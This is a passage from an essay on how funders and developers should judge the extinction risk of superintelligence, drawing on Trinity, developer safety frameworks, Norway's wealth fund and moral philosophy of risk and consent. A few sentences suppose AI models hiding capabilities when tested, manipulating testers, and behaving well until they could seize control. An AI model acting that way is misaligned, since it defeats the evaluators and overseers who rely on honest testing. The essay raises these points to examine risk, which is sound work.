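The closest precedent is the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and three of them studied the risk. They judged this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", as Häggström notes. He takes this as evidence that the decision to go ahead was made despite remaining doubt. But the report he cites dates from 1946, so its last sentence is poor evidence of what the people who approved the test had been told.

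The best-known number comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit would have allowed about 6,900 expected deaths. The physicists' own report gives no such probability, so the story is better evidence of what Compton thought acceptable than of what anyone had calculated. The physicists could at least use equations to answer their question. There is no comparable theory for AI, so nobody could now show that a developer meets Compton's limit.

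### What developers and the European Union have adopted

Leading developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Häggström describes OpenAI's first, from December 2023, which graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of these grades became the model's overall grade and determined what OpenAI would allow itself to do with the model. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks.

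These grades describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Two models with the same grade could differ a hundredfold in risk if one had much better safeguards. None of the three companies named an acceptable probability of catastrophe in its original framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't set a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Developers that sign it agree to define levels of risk for several dangers, including loss of control, and to justify which levels they accept. They must define the levels by what models can do, and may add estimates of probability. A funder who wants to apply a 2% limit on the probability of catastrophe must therefore find someone to turn a developer's test results into a probability.

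Häggström doubts that tests of AI models can support a fixed limit on acceptable risk. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet. A capable model might notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework listed such concealment among the abilities the company did not yet test for. Developers also have to run a model internally before they can test it, so a model skilled at manipulation could influence its testers.

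### When estimates disagree

If a funder trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%, the average is about 10%, five times a limit of 2%. The average depends mostly on the higher estimate. It would rise only to 10.5% if the optimist raised her figure tenfold, to 1%, but it would fall to 5% if the pessimist halved his. To bring the average below 2%, the funder would have to give the pessimist less than a 10% chance of being right.

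Some forecasters prefer to combine forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. Here that gives 1.6%, which is closer to the optimist's forecast than the ordinary average is, and the funder may invest. This method can be sensible when several people have made noisy readings of the same evidence, but the funder in this example thinks that one of two incompatible accounts of AI is correct and cannot tell which. If she invests, there is a 50% chance that she is exposing people to a 20% risk, and the ordinary average counts that risk in full.

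Using the highest published estimate would be even more cautious, but every decision would then depend on Yudkowsky's 95% alone. A funder does better to decide how much weight each forecaster deserves before she looks at what the weights imply for her investment. She should also check which event the forecasts are about. The superforecasters' and AI experts' median tournament forecasts for extinction by 2100 average 1.7%. This is below a limit of 2%, but including the permanent loss of human control could easily raise the figure above it.

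### Who has to show that the risk is small

Häggström argues that developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before deploying a model, and that they have completely failed to do so. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed more research. He finds this uncomfortably similar to the end of the physicists' report.

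Aaronson, by contrast, suggested that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did some small fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and power saws. When he wrote this, he knew of no deaths from ChatGPT. His main example is nuclear power. He says that campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s made proving reactors safe so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuels instead, and that the campaigners never suspected they were doing harm.

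The example is a good reason not to demand proof of perfect safety. But waiting for deaths is a poor alternative, because an AI that intended to take control would have reason to cause no trouble until it could succeed. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if every release carried a 2% risk of catastrophe, the world would still get through 35 releases about half the time. Rejecting a 2% risk at the usual 95% confidence level would take 149 releases without a catastrophe, and even that record would provide little evidence about a much more capable model.

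The burden of proof can also depend on who is deciding. A government ought to have evidence of danger before it bans a technology, because a ban takes the technology away from everyone. A funder who declines to invest takes nothing that belongs to the developer. Since the developer is asking for her money and knows far more about its models than she does, she can reasonably expect it to show that the risk is acceptable.

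### From a limit to a funding rule

A funder should compare her limit with the risk from the whole industry, because her own marginal risk will almost always be far below 2%. This makes the rule strict for people who buy existing shares. They add almost nothing to the risk, so they would need a different reason to refuse, such as not wanting to profit from a project that nobody should be carrying out.

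The simplest rule is to fund no developer while the industry's total risk is above the limit. This rule is hard to evade, but it gives a developer no reason to become safer unless the funder states what would change her mind. Even then, a developer might do everything she asked and still get nothing because its rivals were reckless.

An investor who pays in stages can respond to new evidence. She might promise $10 million in four equal parts, one before each new generation of models, and ask independent forecasters to estimate the industry's cumulative risk before each payment. If they estimated 1%, then 1.5%, then 2.4%, and the last figure exceeded her limit, she would stop after two payments and the developer would have $5 million. This can work with a young company that needs the remaining money. It would have had little effect on Anthropic, which had plenty of cash even before its public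 offering, and it can't be used by buyers of listed shares, who have no later payment to withhold.

A lender or grantmaker can instead require certain kinds of evidence about the risk. She might require outside testing before the developer uses a model internally, since testing before release comes too late for some of the dangers Häggström describes. She might also require the developer to give access to assessors it neither chooses nor pays. If the developer can choose or pay its assessors, a 2% limit on estimated risk mainly encourages it to find one who will give an estimate below that.

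### Norway's "unacceptable risk" standard

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas income and is worth $2.3 trillion, has tried to limit risk without setting a numerical limit. The Norwegian Government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022) allowed it to exclude a company if there was "an unacceptable risk" that the company contributed to serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage or other particularly serious breaches of ethical norms. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and made recommendations to Norges Bank, the central bank, which made the decisions.

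The Council on Ethics (2005) explained the standard when it recommended excluding Wal-Mart over working conditions in its stores and at its suppliers. The council assessed how likely serious violations were in the future, using past conduct as evidence, and did not think it had to prove every allegation. It also tied the word "unacceptable" to the seriousness of the act, which suggests that a lower probability is enough for a graver harm. The violations had to be linked to the company's business and serve its interests. The company also had to have either contributed actively to the violations or known about them without trying to prevent them.

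Wal-Mart never answered the council's questions. It published figures on inspections of its suppliers, but its own employees carried out 85% of them, and only 8% of inspections in 2004 were unannounced. A funder has the same reason to be wary of safety tests that a developer runs itself.

A developer would easily meet most of the council's criteria. It builds the dangerous system itself, for its own benefit, and in Anthropic's case has warned of catastrophe in its prospectus. The prevention criterion is harder to meet because developers do spend money on safety. Norges Bank could also consider whether a company was doing what could be expected to reduce the risk within a reasonable time. No harm is more serious than extinction, so a credence of 10% would surely be unacceptable under this standard, but it is unclear whether a credence of 0.1% would be.

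When the evidence was uncertain, the bank could place a company under observation instead of excluding it. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice in those years and put 23 under observation, normally for four years. Twelve observations ended, two of them in exclusion. Observation resembles payment in stages, though four years is a long time to watch an AI developer. The bank also had to consider first whether it could lower the risk by using its shareholder rights. An investor in Anthropic is unlikely to be able to do this, because the founders have kept voting control.

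The fund did use numerical limits for coal, and it had to correct them. The first rule covered companies that based more than 30% of their business on coal burned for power, so it did not cover large companies for which coal was only one of several businesses. In 2019 Norway added limits on total tonnage and generating capacity. A risk limit for each model release has a similar gap, because every release can pass while the total risk grows.

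The standard has not led to any new exclusions since late 2025. In summer 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar and several Israeli companies on the council's advice, and the US government protested the Caterpillar sale. On November 4 Norway's parliament asked for a review, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The ministry's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the words "unacceptable risk", but the council can now only report a company to the bank, which may talk to the company, vote at its meetings or sell the shares as part of ordinary management. The council says it applies the same threshold as before, but it no longer publishes its assessments of these companies. By mid-October 2026 the fund had not divested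 from any company under the interim rules, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

On October 15, 2026, a government-appointed committee recommended giving Norges Bank more of the responsibility, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Its proposals would permanently end the council's right to recommend exclusions and would let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers from some allied countries. The council's head, Brandtzæg, has said he will resign if the government adopts them, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government expects to present its own plan in spring 2027. The Norwegian bank DNB still uses the same wording in its *Group Instruction for Responsible Investment* (2026), which allows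 it to exclude companies that pose an "unacceptable risk" of contributing to such violations.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told Reuters that ten companies, mostly American technology firms, now make up more than 20% of the fund's share portfolio, so a single decision can have much greater consequences than before. The more a fund depends on AI companies, the more money it would therefore lose by excluding them. A funder who wants to keep to her limit should write down the number, the evidence she will accept and who will decide, and she should do this before she has much to lose.

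### Whether any number is arbitrary

Nobody can show that 2% is the right limit rather than 1.9% or 2.1%, but the exact number matters only to people whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe is close to it, as Aaronson's was. A funder whose estimate is 20% gets the same answer from every limit between one in a million and 19%, which is how Häggström can reject current AI development without naming a limit of his own. Expected-value calculations also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how quickly extra wealth loses its value in Jones's model.

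The sudden change at the limit is harder to defend. Someone might accept a 1.9% risk to make people somewhat richer, then refuse a 2.1% risk to give them each another 1,400 years of life. That would be difficult to justify on grounds of welfare alone if she were certain of both probabilities and both benefits. In practice she is certain of none of these, and developers seeking money have an incentive to exaggerate the benefits. A fixed limit prevents them from justifying ever larger risks by promising ever larger benefits. Some moral theories set such limits for a different reason, as part of a constraint on how people may treat one another.

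### The risks of not building

A limit on the risk from AI doesn't account for the dangers that AI might remove. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at well over 2% even before considering AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. If AI prevented more catastrophes than it caused, a funder who refused to support it because of a 2% limit would make extinction more likely.

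She can avoid this by applying the limit to the net change in risk. Suppose that threats other than AI carry a 7% risk this century. If superintelligence added 10 points and cut the other threats to 3%, the total would rise by 6 points to 13%, and she should refuse. If it added 5 points and removed the other threats entirely, the total would fall to 5%, and her limit would give her no reason to object. The limit is still fixed, since wealth and longer lives don't raise it. But she has to compare building now with both never building and building later, because a safer superintelligence built later could remove most of the same threats.

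The size of those other threats is also disputed. The commenter who thought success might end the series of draws considered the risk of literal extinction from anything but AI vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, and so favored pausing AI for at least several decades. *On extinction risk over time and AI* allows one more exception, for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by an oppressive world government that had won the race to powerful AI. The usual version of this argument is about China, and Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

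Someone who applies the limit and refuses a net risk of 3%, even though success would end aging, still accepts the deaths of many people whom superintelligence might have saved. A defender of the limit has to say that avoiding the gamble justifies those deaths, or that nobody has the right to take the gamble on their behalf.

A fixed limit would also stop a funder from backing a careful developer that could lower the industry's total risk from 20% to 15%. She could make an exception for such a developer, but she should ask for strong evidence, because founders have often made this argument. By Häggström's account, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. A funder who accepted the argument each time would have helped start three more competitors.

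## Moral constraints on exposing people to risk

Someone who believes that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives can object to superintelligence even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Her argument might run as follows:

1. It is wrong to kill people without their consent for the benefit of others.
2. It is also wrong, without a special justification, to impose a serious risk of killing them.
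3. Building superintelligence imposes such a risk on everyone.
4. Developers have no special justification.
5. Therefore, building superintelligence is wrong.

This argument concerns developers. Whether their funders share in the wrong is a separate question. Few people would dispute the first premise. The second and third are harder to defend than they look, because everyone imposes some risk of death on others, and it isn't obvious which of those risks are serious enough to be wrong. The fourth depends partly on whether people have consented to the risk or could receive compensation for it.

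### Whether developers impose the risk

The third premise is about killing, so the relevant probability is lower than the probability of a catastrophe, which includes cases where an AI takes permanent control but lets people live. A person who thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, and that half of all catastrophes would be deadly, should use 10%. She may also think it wrong to risk placing everyone under an AI's control forever, but an argument for that would need a different first premise.

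A developer might argue that it imposes no risk because a rival would build superintelligence anyway. This matters a great deal for expected value, but less for a side constraint, which governs what a person does to others. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in a hundred chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger, knowing that someone else would have done so if he had refused. The stranger was in the same danger either way, but most people would say that the man wronged him. A developer that could show its system was safer than a rival's would have a better defense, since it would be lowering everyone's risk. It would then be claiming a special justification, and so challenging the fourth premise.

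The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that extinction is special. Everyone alive will eventually die without AI, so he calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But every murder only brings forward a death that was going to happen, so this argument would also excuse murder. His stronger point is that AI is the only plausible way to escape death. That point is about the size of AI's benefits, and it supports Bostrom's calculation more than it weakens the third premise.

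### Why a ban on all risk would forbid driving

Decker also points out that people who drive to work may run somebody over, and people who talk to a friend may pass on the flu. If imposing any risk of death were wrong, driving and talking would both be wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that nobody may violate people's rights for the general good, had already raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation.

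He considered a rule that an action violates a person's rights if its expected harm to her reaches some fixed value. That value can't be higher than a penny's worth of harm, because in the natural-rights tradition stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes, then a one-in-a-billion chance of death is a penny's worth of expected harm. Someone who drives past the same neighbors every day for years may well expose them to a greater risk than that.

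Societies consider more than probability in such cases. Nozick compares running trains with a compulsory game of Russian roulette, played with a revolver that has so many chambers that the game is no more dangerous to its victim than a train is to a passerby. People allow the trains and forbid the game because trains are useful. Someone who believes in rights can't easily give this explanation, since rights are supposed to protect people even when violating them would be useful.

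Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that a ban on ever risking a broken promise would forbid every action, because any action has some tiny chance of breaking a promise the person has forgotten. He also considers the opposite rule, which forbids an action only when it is certain to do the wrong in question. Almost nothing is certain, so this rule would hardly ever apply. If the rule against killing worked this way, a developer could go ahead at a 99% risk of killing everyone if the benefits were large enough.

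### Probability cut-offs

The obvious compromise is to set a threshold for the risk of killing people, below which large enough benefits can justify the risk. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a threshold.

Even a well-chosen cut-off leads to a paradox. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrated it with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the skier, and she doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose she may shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each 4% likely to be innocent. She may shoot either one, whatever she does about the other. But if she shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.8%,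 so she may not shoot both and has to let one of the two groups of ten die, no matter which.

She could avoid the paradox by applying the cut-off to the total risk from all her actions, so that the first shot makes the second one wrong. Huemer replies that this would end criminal trials. Suppose courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the 5% cut-off, or one in 20,000. After 1,026 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would exceed 5%, and the courts would have to close. If other people's actions counted too, how much proof one jury needed would depend on how many defendants other juries had convicted.

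Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off differently in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*. They argue that the paradox disappears if the constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 4% chance that he is innocent and the rescuer shoots him. Nobody can object to the combined 7.8% risk, so the rescuer may shoot both. Courts may likewise stay open because each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment.

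But a cut-off for the risk to each person can permit mass killing. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. If the cut-off is a 10% risk to any one person, he has to use the missile, because the brother's risk is slightly over the limit while each civilian has only a 10% chance of living in the chosen city.

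### Weighing the constraint by its probability

Huemer concludes that the constraint should not be absolute. If the certainty of killing someone is a reason of weight W against an action, then a probability p of killing them is a reason of weight p × W, which large enough benefits can outweigh. This weight changes gradually with the probability, so the paradox of the two skiers does not arise. The constraint is still strong if W is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a rule that permits killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, which makes one killing as bad as failing to prevent 1,000 deaths.

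This rule limits the risk that a developer of superintelligence may accept. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or save everyone now alive from dying of old age. If killing were no worse than failing to save, the limit would be 50%. If killing is 1,000 times worse, the limit is about 0.1%, or about 0.01% if success would save only one person in ten. The limit is higher if we count years of life instead of lives. On Bostrom's figures, a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person and success adds 1,360, so the limit is 3.3% even if taking a year is 1,000 times worse than failing to add one.

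Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong can use a similar method if she puts a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of people is worth at most 100, while killing one innocent person has a value of −1,000. No benefit can then justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10%. If 8 billion people could die instead of one, the acceptable risk depends on whether each death counts separately. If it does, a developer may accept a risk of only about one in 80 billion. If breaking the rule has a value of −1,000 however many people die, the developer may accept about 9%. Neither answer is attractive, since the first is close to a ban on all risk, and the second treats killing everyone as no worse than killing one person.

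Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks it is a mistake to multiply wrongs by probabilities at all. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, a 10% chance of lying does not necessarily express a tenth as much disrespect. Actions with the same probability of killing can also differ morally. Tenenbaum says he drives and shoots so badly that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fired at from ten meters away. Still, offering someone a ride doesn't endanger them in the relevant sense, whereas firing at them does.

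Tenenbaum proposes treating endangering people as a distinct kind of action, different from both killing them and exposing them to trivial risks. As an illustration, he suggests that people may impose trivial risks for small goods, but may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good. A driver may therefore start a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a motorist who cut him off. His proposal is also an answer to Decker, who writes that anyone who starts arguing about the numbers has accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter. On Tenenbaum's account, a probability can help show what kind of action someone is performing, but whether the action is wrong still depends on the rule for actions of that kind.

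Whether someone may impose a risk also depends on what they know. Tenenbaum imagines charging children to pet a llama that he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that she would be in agony for the rest of her life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but he thinks that with so much more at stake he may no longer count as knowing that it won't spit, and he should not let her pet it. Similarly, a developer could have enough evidence to release an ordinary chatbot but too little to release a system that might kill everyone, even if both had passed the same tests. Tenenbaum also says that someone who isn't sure whether the man next to a terrorist is a bodyguard or a bystander must find out before shooting. A developer that doesn't know whether its system will kill people would have the same duty, and current testing may not be good enough to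 fulfill it.

This approach's weakness is that it leaves a lot to judgment. Tenenbaum accepts that the boundary between trivial risk and endangerment is vague. A 10% risk of killing everyone is plainly endangerment, but his sample rule allows endangerment for the sake of a very significant good. Developers would say that ending most disease is such a good.

### A right that only a fair system can override

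The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the strict position that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He argues that others may override a person's right only if the exposure is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Driving passes this test for most people because, in return for facing some danger from other drivers, they can drive, ride buses and have food delivered to their shops.

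Nozick discusses a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each would gain more from this freedom than she lost. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never receives a comparable benefit. The fact that the adults around her faced the same dangers when they were young does little to make her case fair.

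A developer of superintelligence would struggle to meet Hansson's conditions. The risk isn't reciprocal, since a few companies endanger everyone and hardly anyone else could impose a similar danger on them. A government could make the arrangement fairer by taxing the profits and sharing them widely. But it also has to work to the advantage of each person exposed. If ten million people in poor or isolated places would get neither wealth nor medicine from superintelligence, they would keep their right not to be exposed to the risk, and a developer would wrong them even if the risk were 0.01%.

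Taken that strictly, though, Hansson's test might also rule out roads, because someone who never travels and lives beside a highway may lose more from cars than she gains. Hansson could answer that the relevant system is everything society does that involves risk, including the ambulances and power stations that benefit her. But a developer could likewise claim that modern life as a whole still benefits everyone, even with a small risk of extinction added. To block that argument, defenders of the right need to require each large new risk to benefit the people it endangers, and to explain why roads did not need to meet this requirement.

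### Whether each person could reject the rule

Contractualists think an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. They compare people's objections one at a time, so a million people's small conveniences do not add up to outweigh one person's death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version, but in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he writes that his two particular contributions to this way of thinking, including the theory itself, "may well have been mistakes". He still finds the underlying idea appealing, that people should be able to justify their actions to everyone affected.

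Contractualists disagree about risk. Suppose a disease will leave ten million children with a limp. A vaccine would prevent this, but it gives each child a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction that no doctor can predict. Every child has a good reason to want the vaccine beforehand, but about ten will die from it, and each of them will lose more than any other child gains.

Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand, and would allow the vaccine. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends this approach using cases of mass vaccination. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, he breaks a large program into individual gambles. If the gamble is in each child's interest, it is hard to see how offering it to every child could be wrong. The approach also fits everyday behavior, since people bike to the store to save half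 an hour even if walking would be slightly safer.

Ex post contractualists consider the outcomes people end up with. Zameska explains that on this view the full outcome counts, however improbable it was, so the ten children who die have a very strong objection. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that contractualists face a dilemma. Those who consider actual outcomes find it difficult to justify the risks of most public policies, while those who consider only expected outcomes have trouble explaining how their view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

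A case from Tenenbaum shows why each person's prospects alone may not settle whether imposing a risk is permissible. City officials tell him that if he drives to buy running shoes, his car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. It would plainly be wrong for him to go, even though each of the 7 billion people alive would face a risk of only one in 7 billion, which is the kind of risk that people impose all the time for trivial reasons.

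### When either everyone dies or no one does

In the vaccine case, planners can be almost certain that a few people will die and the rest will benefit. With extinction, either everyone dies or no one does. This removes some of the difficulties with cut-offs. A 10% risk of killing everyone is a 10% risk for each person, so a developer can't get below a cut-off by spreading the danger over many people, as Huemer's soldier does with his missile.

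Repeated extinction risks also fall on the same people, so a limit on them can sensibly cover all companies' releases together, whereas it would be absurd for a jury to demand more proof because other juries had convicted other defendants. Tenenbaum gives an example of how a harmless action can become wrong through repetition. A man sometimes takes his dog in the elevator at work, although one colleague, whom he can't identify, would have a severe allergic reaction if an elevator trapped them together. The chance is tiny, and he does nothing wrong. Then he becomes the elevator operator and brings the dog every day. Each trip is as safe as before, but the series of trips is wrong. A developer that releases a more capable model every few months is more like the elevator operator than the occasional passenger.

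The first premise needs a change, however, because it concerns killing some people for the benefit of others. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit, and if it went well, nobody would have been killed. In a closer comparison from Häggström, a taxi driver suggests jumping a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing himself and the family in the back seat. They would all share the time saved and the danger, so he would not be sacrificing any of them for someone else, but he would still wrong his passengers if he jumped without asking. The premise should therefore forbid killing people without their consent, whoever benefits. The size of the benefit still matters, since the jump would be much easier to justify if one of the passengers were having a heart attack.

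A contractualist who considers prospects sets the limit by the person with the strongest objection. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 33% for an average person with 40 years left, 67% for someone with ten years left, and 20% for a child who can expect another 80. The limit is therefore at most 20%. It is lower if some people would gain less than 20 years, and zero if anyone would gain nothing, because that person could reject any risk.

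Considering outcomes is less helpful here. If the full outcome counts whatever its probability, everyone has the same objection to a 0.01% risk of extinction as to a 10% risk. But people who would die of old age without superintelligence could object just as strongly to a principle that forbids building it, because they might have lived for another 1,400 years. Contractualists can't choose sensibly between these objections without considering the probabilities. Considering prospects goes wrong in the virus case because each person's risk is tiny but someone will almost certainly die. A small risk of extinction involves no such near-certain death, so the main defect of considering prospects is absent. Contractualists should therefore judge this risk by people's prospects, even if they judge vaccines by outcomes.

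### Foreseeing the risk without intending the harm

No developer is trying to kill everyone, which matters a great deal according to the doctrine of double effect. Someone who accepts the doctrine may hold that intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but that harming them as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible. The usual example contrasts bombing civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender with bombing a military target knowing that some civilians will die.

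Huemer thinks the doctrine still faces a form of the problem of risk. A driver who can't be sure that he won't hit anyone can still be fairly sure that he doesn't intend to, so the doctrine might handle his case. But if a soldier intends to kill a man who may or may not be innocent, the doctrine's defenders have to say how likely innocence must be before the killing is forbidden.

However high the risk, a developer does not break the ban on intended harm, because its plans do not require anyone to die. If the first premise covered only intentional killing, the argument would fail. But someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger for a bet doesn't intend a death either, and may hope that the chamber is empty. He acts wrongly because he knowingly endangers the stranger for a poor reason. Tenenbaum likewise says that a rule against killing can apply to deaths that a person merely foresees.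 Without an intention to kill, a developer is more like a reckless driver than a murderer, but recklessness can also be a serious wrong.

So a good outcome would not settle whether the developer acted rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who recklessly endangers another person may have violated that person's rights even if no harm results. Anthropic could not claim it was unaware of the danger, since it warned investors about it in its prospectus.

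### Risks of 0.01%, 1% and 10%

The table applies each view to three probabilities that superintelligence would kill everyone. It assumes that everyone would share the benefits of success and that nobody could obtain them more safely by waiting. The 0.1% cut-off is illustrative.

| View | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any risk of killing | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ban on certain killing only | Permissible for a large enough benefit | Permissible for a large enough benefit | Permissible for a large enough benefit |
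| Cut-off at 0.1% | Permissible for a large enough benefit | Wrong | Wrong |
| Killing is 1,000 times worse than failing to save, counting lives | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same, counting years of life | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Tenenbaum's sample rules | Unclear whether the risk is trivial | Permissible only for a very significant good | Permissible only for a very significant good |
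| Hansson's right | Permissible if the system is fair and benefits each person | The same, but harder to satisfy | Harder still |
| Contractualism by prospects, 20 more years of life | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Contractualism by prospects, greater wealth only | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Contractualism by outcomes | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |

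The row on greater wealth uses Jones's limit of 4.9%, which assumes a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The contractualist limit for 20 more years of life is surprisingly high because contractualists who judge by prospects give no extra weight to killing when the people at risk are also the ones who could benefit. Someone who finds a 10% risk outrageous even on those terms probably thinks the people exposed should make the choice, whatever their prospects.

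The assumption about waiting favors developers, because a safer alternative can make it wrong to impose even a tiny risk. Tenenbaum compares two life-saving pills, one that has bad side effects in one case per million and another that has them in two. A doctor who has both might be wrong to give the second, even though it would be fine to give it if it were the only one available. If a delay would halve a developer's risk from 0.01% to 0.005%, it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths. If superintelligence would save the 170,000 people who now die each day, and killing is no worse than failing to save, the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than two and a half days. If killing is 1,000 times worse, the developer should be willing to wait more than six years.

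## Consent of the people exposed

A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, and operates with his consent, does not wrong him if he dies. She would wrong him by operating without asking, even if the operation cured him. Consent could change the case against superintelligence in the same way, because the argument's first premise forbids killing people without their consent. The premise would not apply to a developer that had everyone's consent, even at a 10% risk.

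Even if everyone alive today accepted the risk, people who don't exist yet could not consent to it. Extinction would leave no later generations to object. But if an AI took permanent control and humanity survived, everyone born afterward would live under an arrangement that only their ancestors had accepted.

Consent can be individual, collective or hypothetical. With individual consent, each person agrees for herself, knowing the facts and free from pressure. With collective consent, a group decides by voting or through representatives, and the decision binds members who disagreed. Hypothetical consent is consent people would give under certain conditions, though nobody has asked them. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering*, on deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, also discusses implied consent, which others infer from how people behave in similar situations.

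A developer might claim that everyone who uses its chatbot has implicitly consented to the risk. Wong objects that this kind of inference assumes people apply the same values in markets as elsewhere. It also lets experts consent for everyone else, since someone has to decide which situations are similar enough. A simpler problem is that users would face the same risk of extinction if they had never opened the chatbot. Their use suggests that they find it useful, but it is weak evidence that they accept the risk.

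### If everyone had a veto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that one patient with no expertise can refuse treatment that many expert physicians recommend. He can do so because the treatment is mainly his own concern. But if all 8 billion people could veto superintelligence, and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 3,000.

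Häggström describes the resulting dilemma, drawing on Hansson, who defends a right against risk. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Geoengineering raises the same problem, because nobody can opt out of particles that a government has sprayed into the atmosphere. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to ask everyone affected and implausible that they would all agree.

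A veto also favors inaction. A woman dying of cancer can't veto a refusal to build the system that might have cured her. Defenders of the veto can reply that the people who refuse did not give her cancer, whereas a developer would create a new danger. That is a good reason to treat building and refusing to build differently, but it doesn't show that one person's refusal should outweigh everyone else's wishes.

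Hansson also objects that informed consent lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. This objection applies to votes as well as vetoes. A developer that offered the world a choice between its own plan and no superintelligence would leave out slower plans that most people might prefer to both.

### A majority of the world

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he says might be too much even for him. Instead, he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks this would require voters well informed about AI risk and elections in which it was a central issue, and in 2025 he saw neither.

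If 60% of the world's people agreed to the risk, 3.2 billion would still face it without having agreed. In Häggström's example, the taxi driver who wants to jump the drawbridge asks three passengers. If two said yes and one said no, he still should not jump. People accept losing a vote about a new road partly because they can try to win the next one, but there would be no next vote after extinction. Someone who believes in a strict right against risk should therefore conclude that majority consent reduces the number of people a developer wrongs but does not make its conduct permissible. For those who don't believe in such a right, a majority of the world has far better authority to take the gamble than a company's board does.

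No existing institution could hold such a vote. About 30% of the world's people are children, and many adults live under governments that don't hold free elections. Wong discusses a less demanding standard, on which a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. The US Congress could authorize an American developer, but it represents only about 4% of the people exposed. An agreement among the governments of most of the world's population would come closer to meeting this standard, although some of those governments have never sought authorization from their own citizens.

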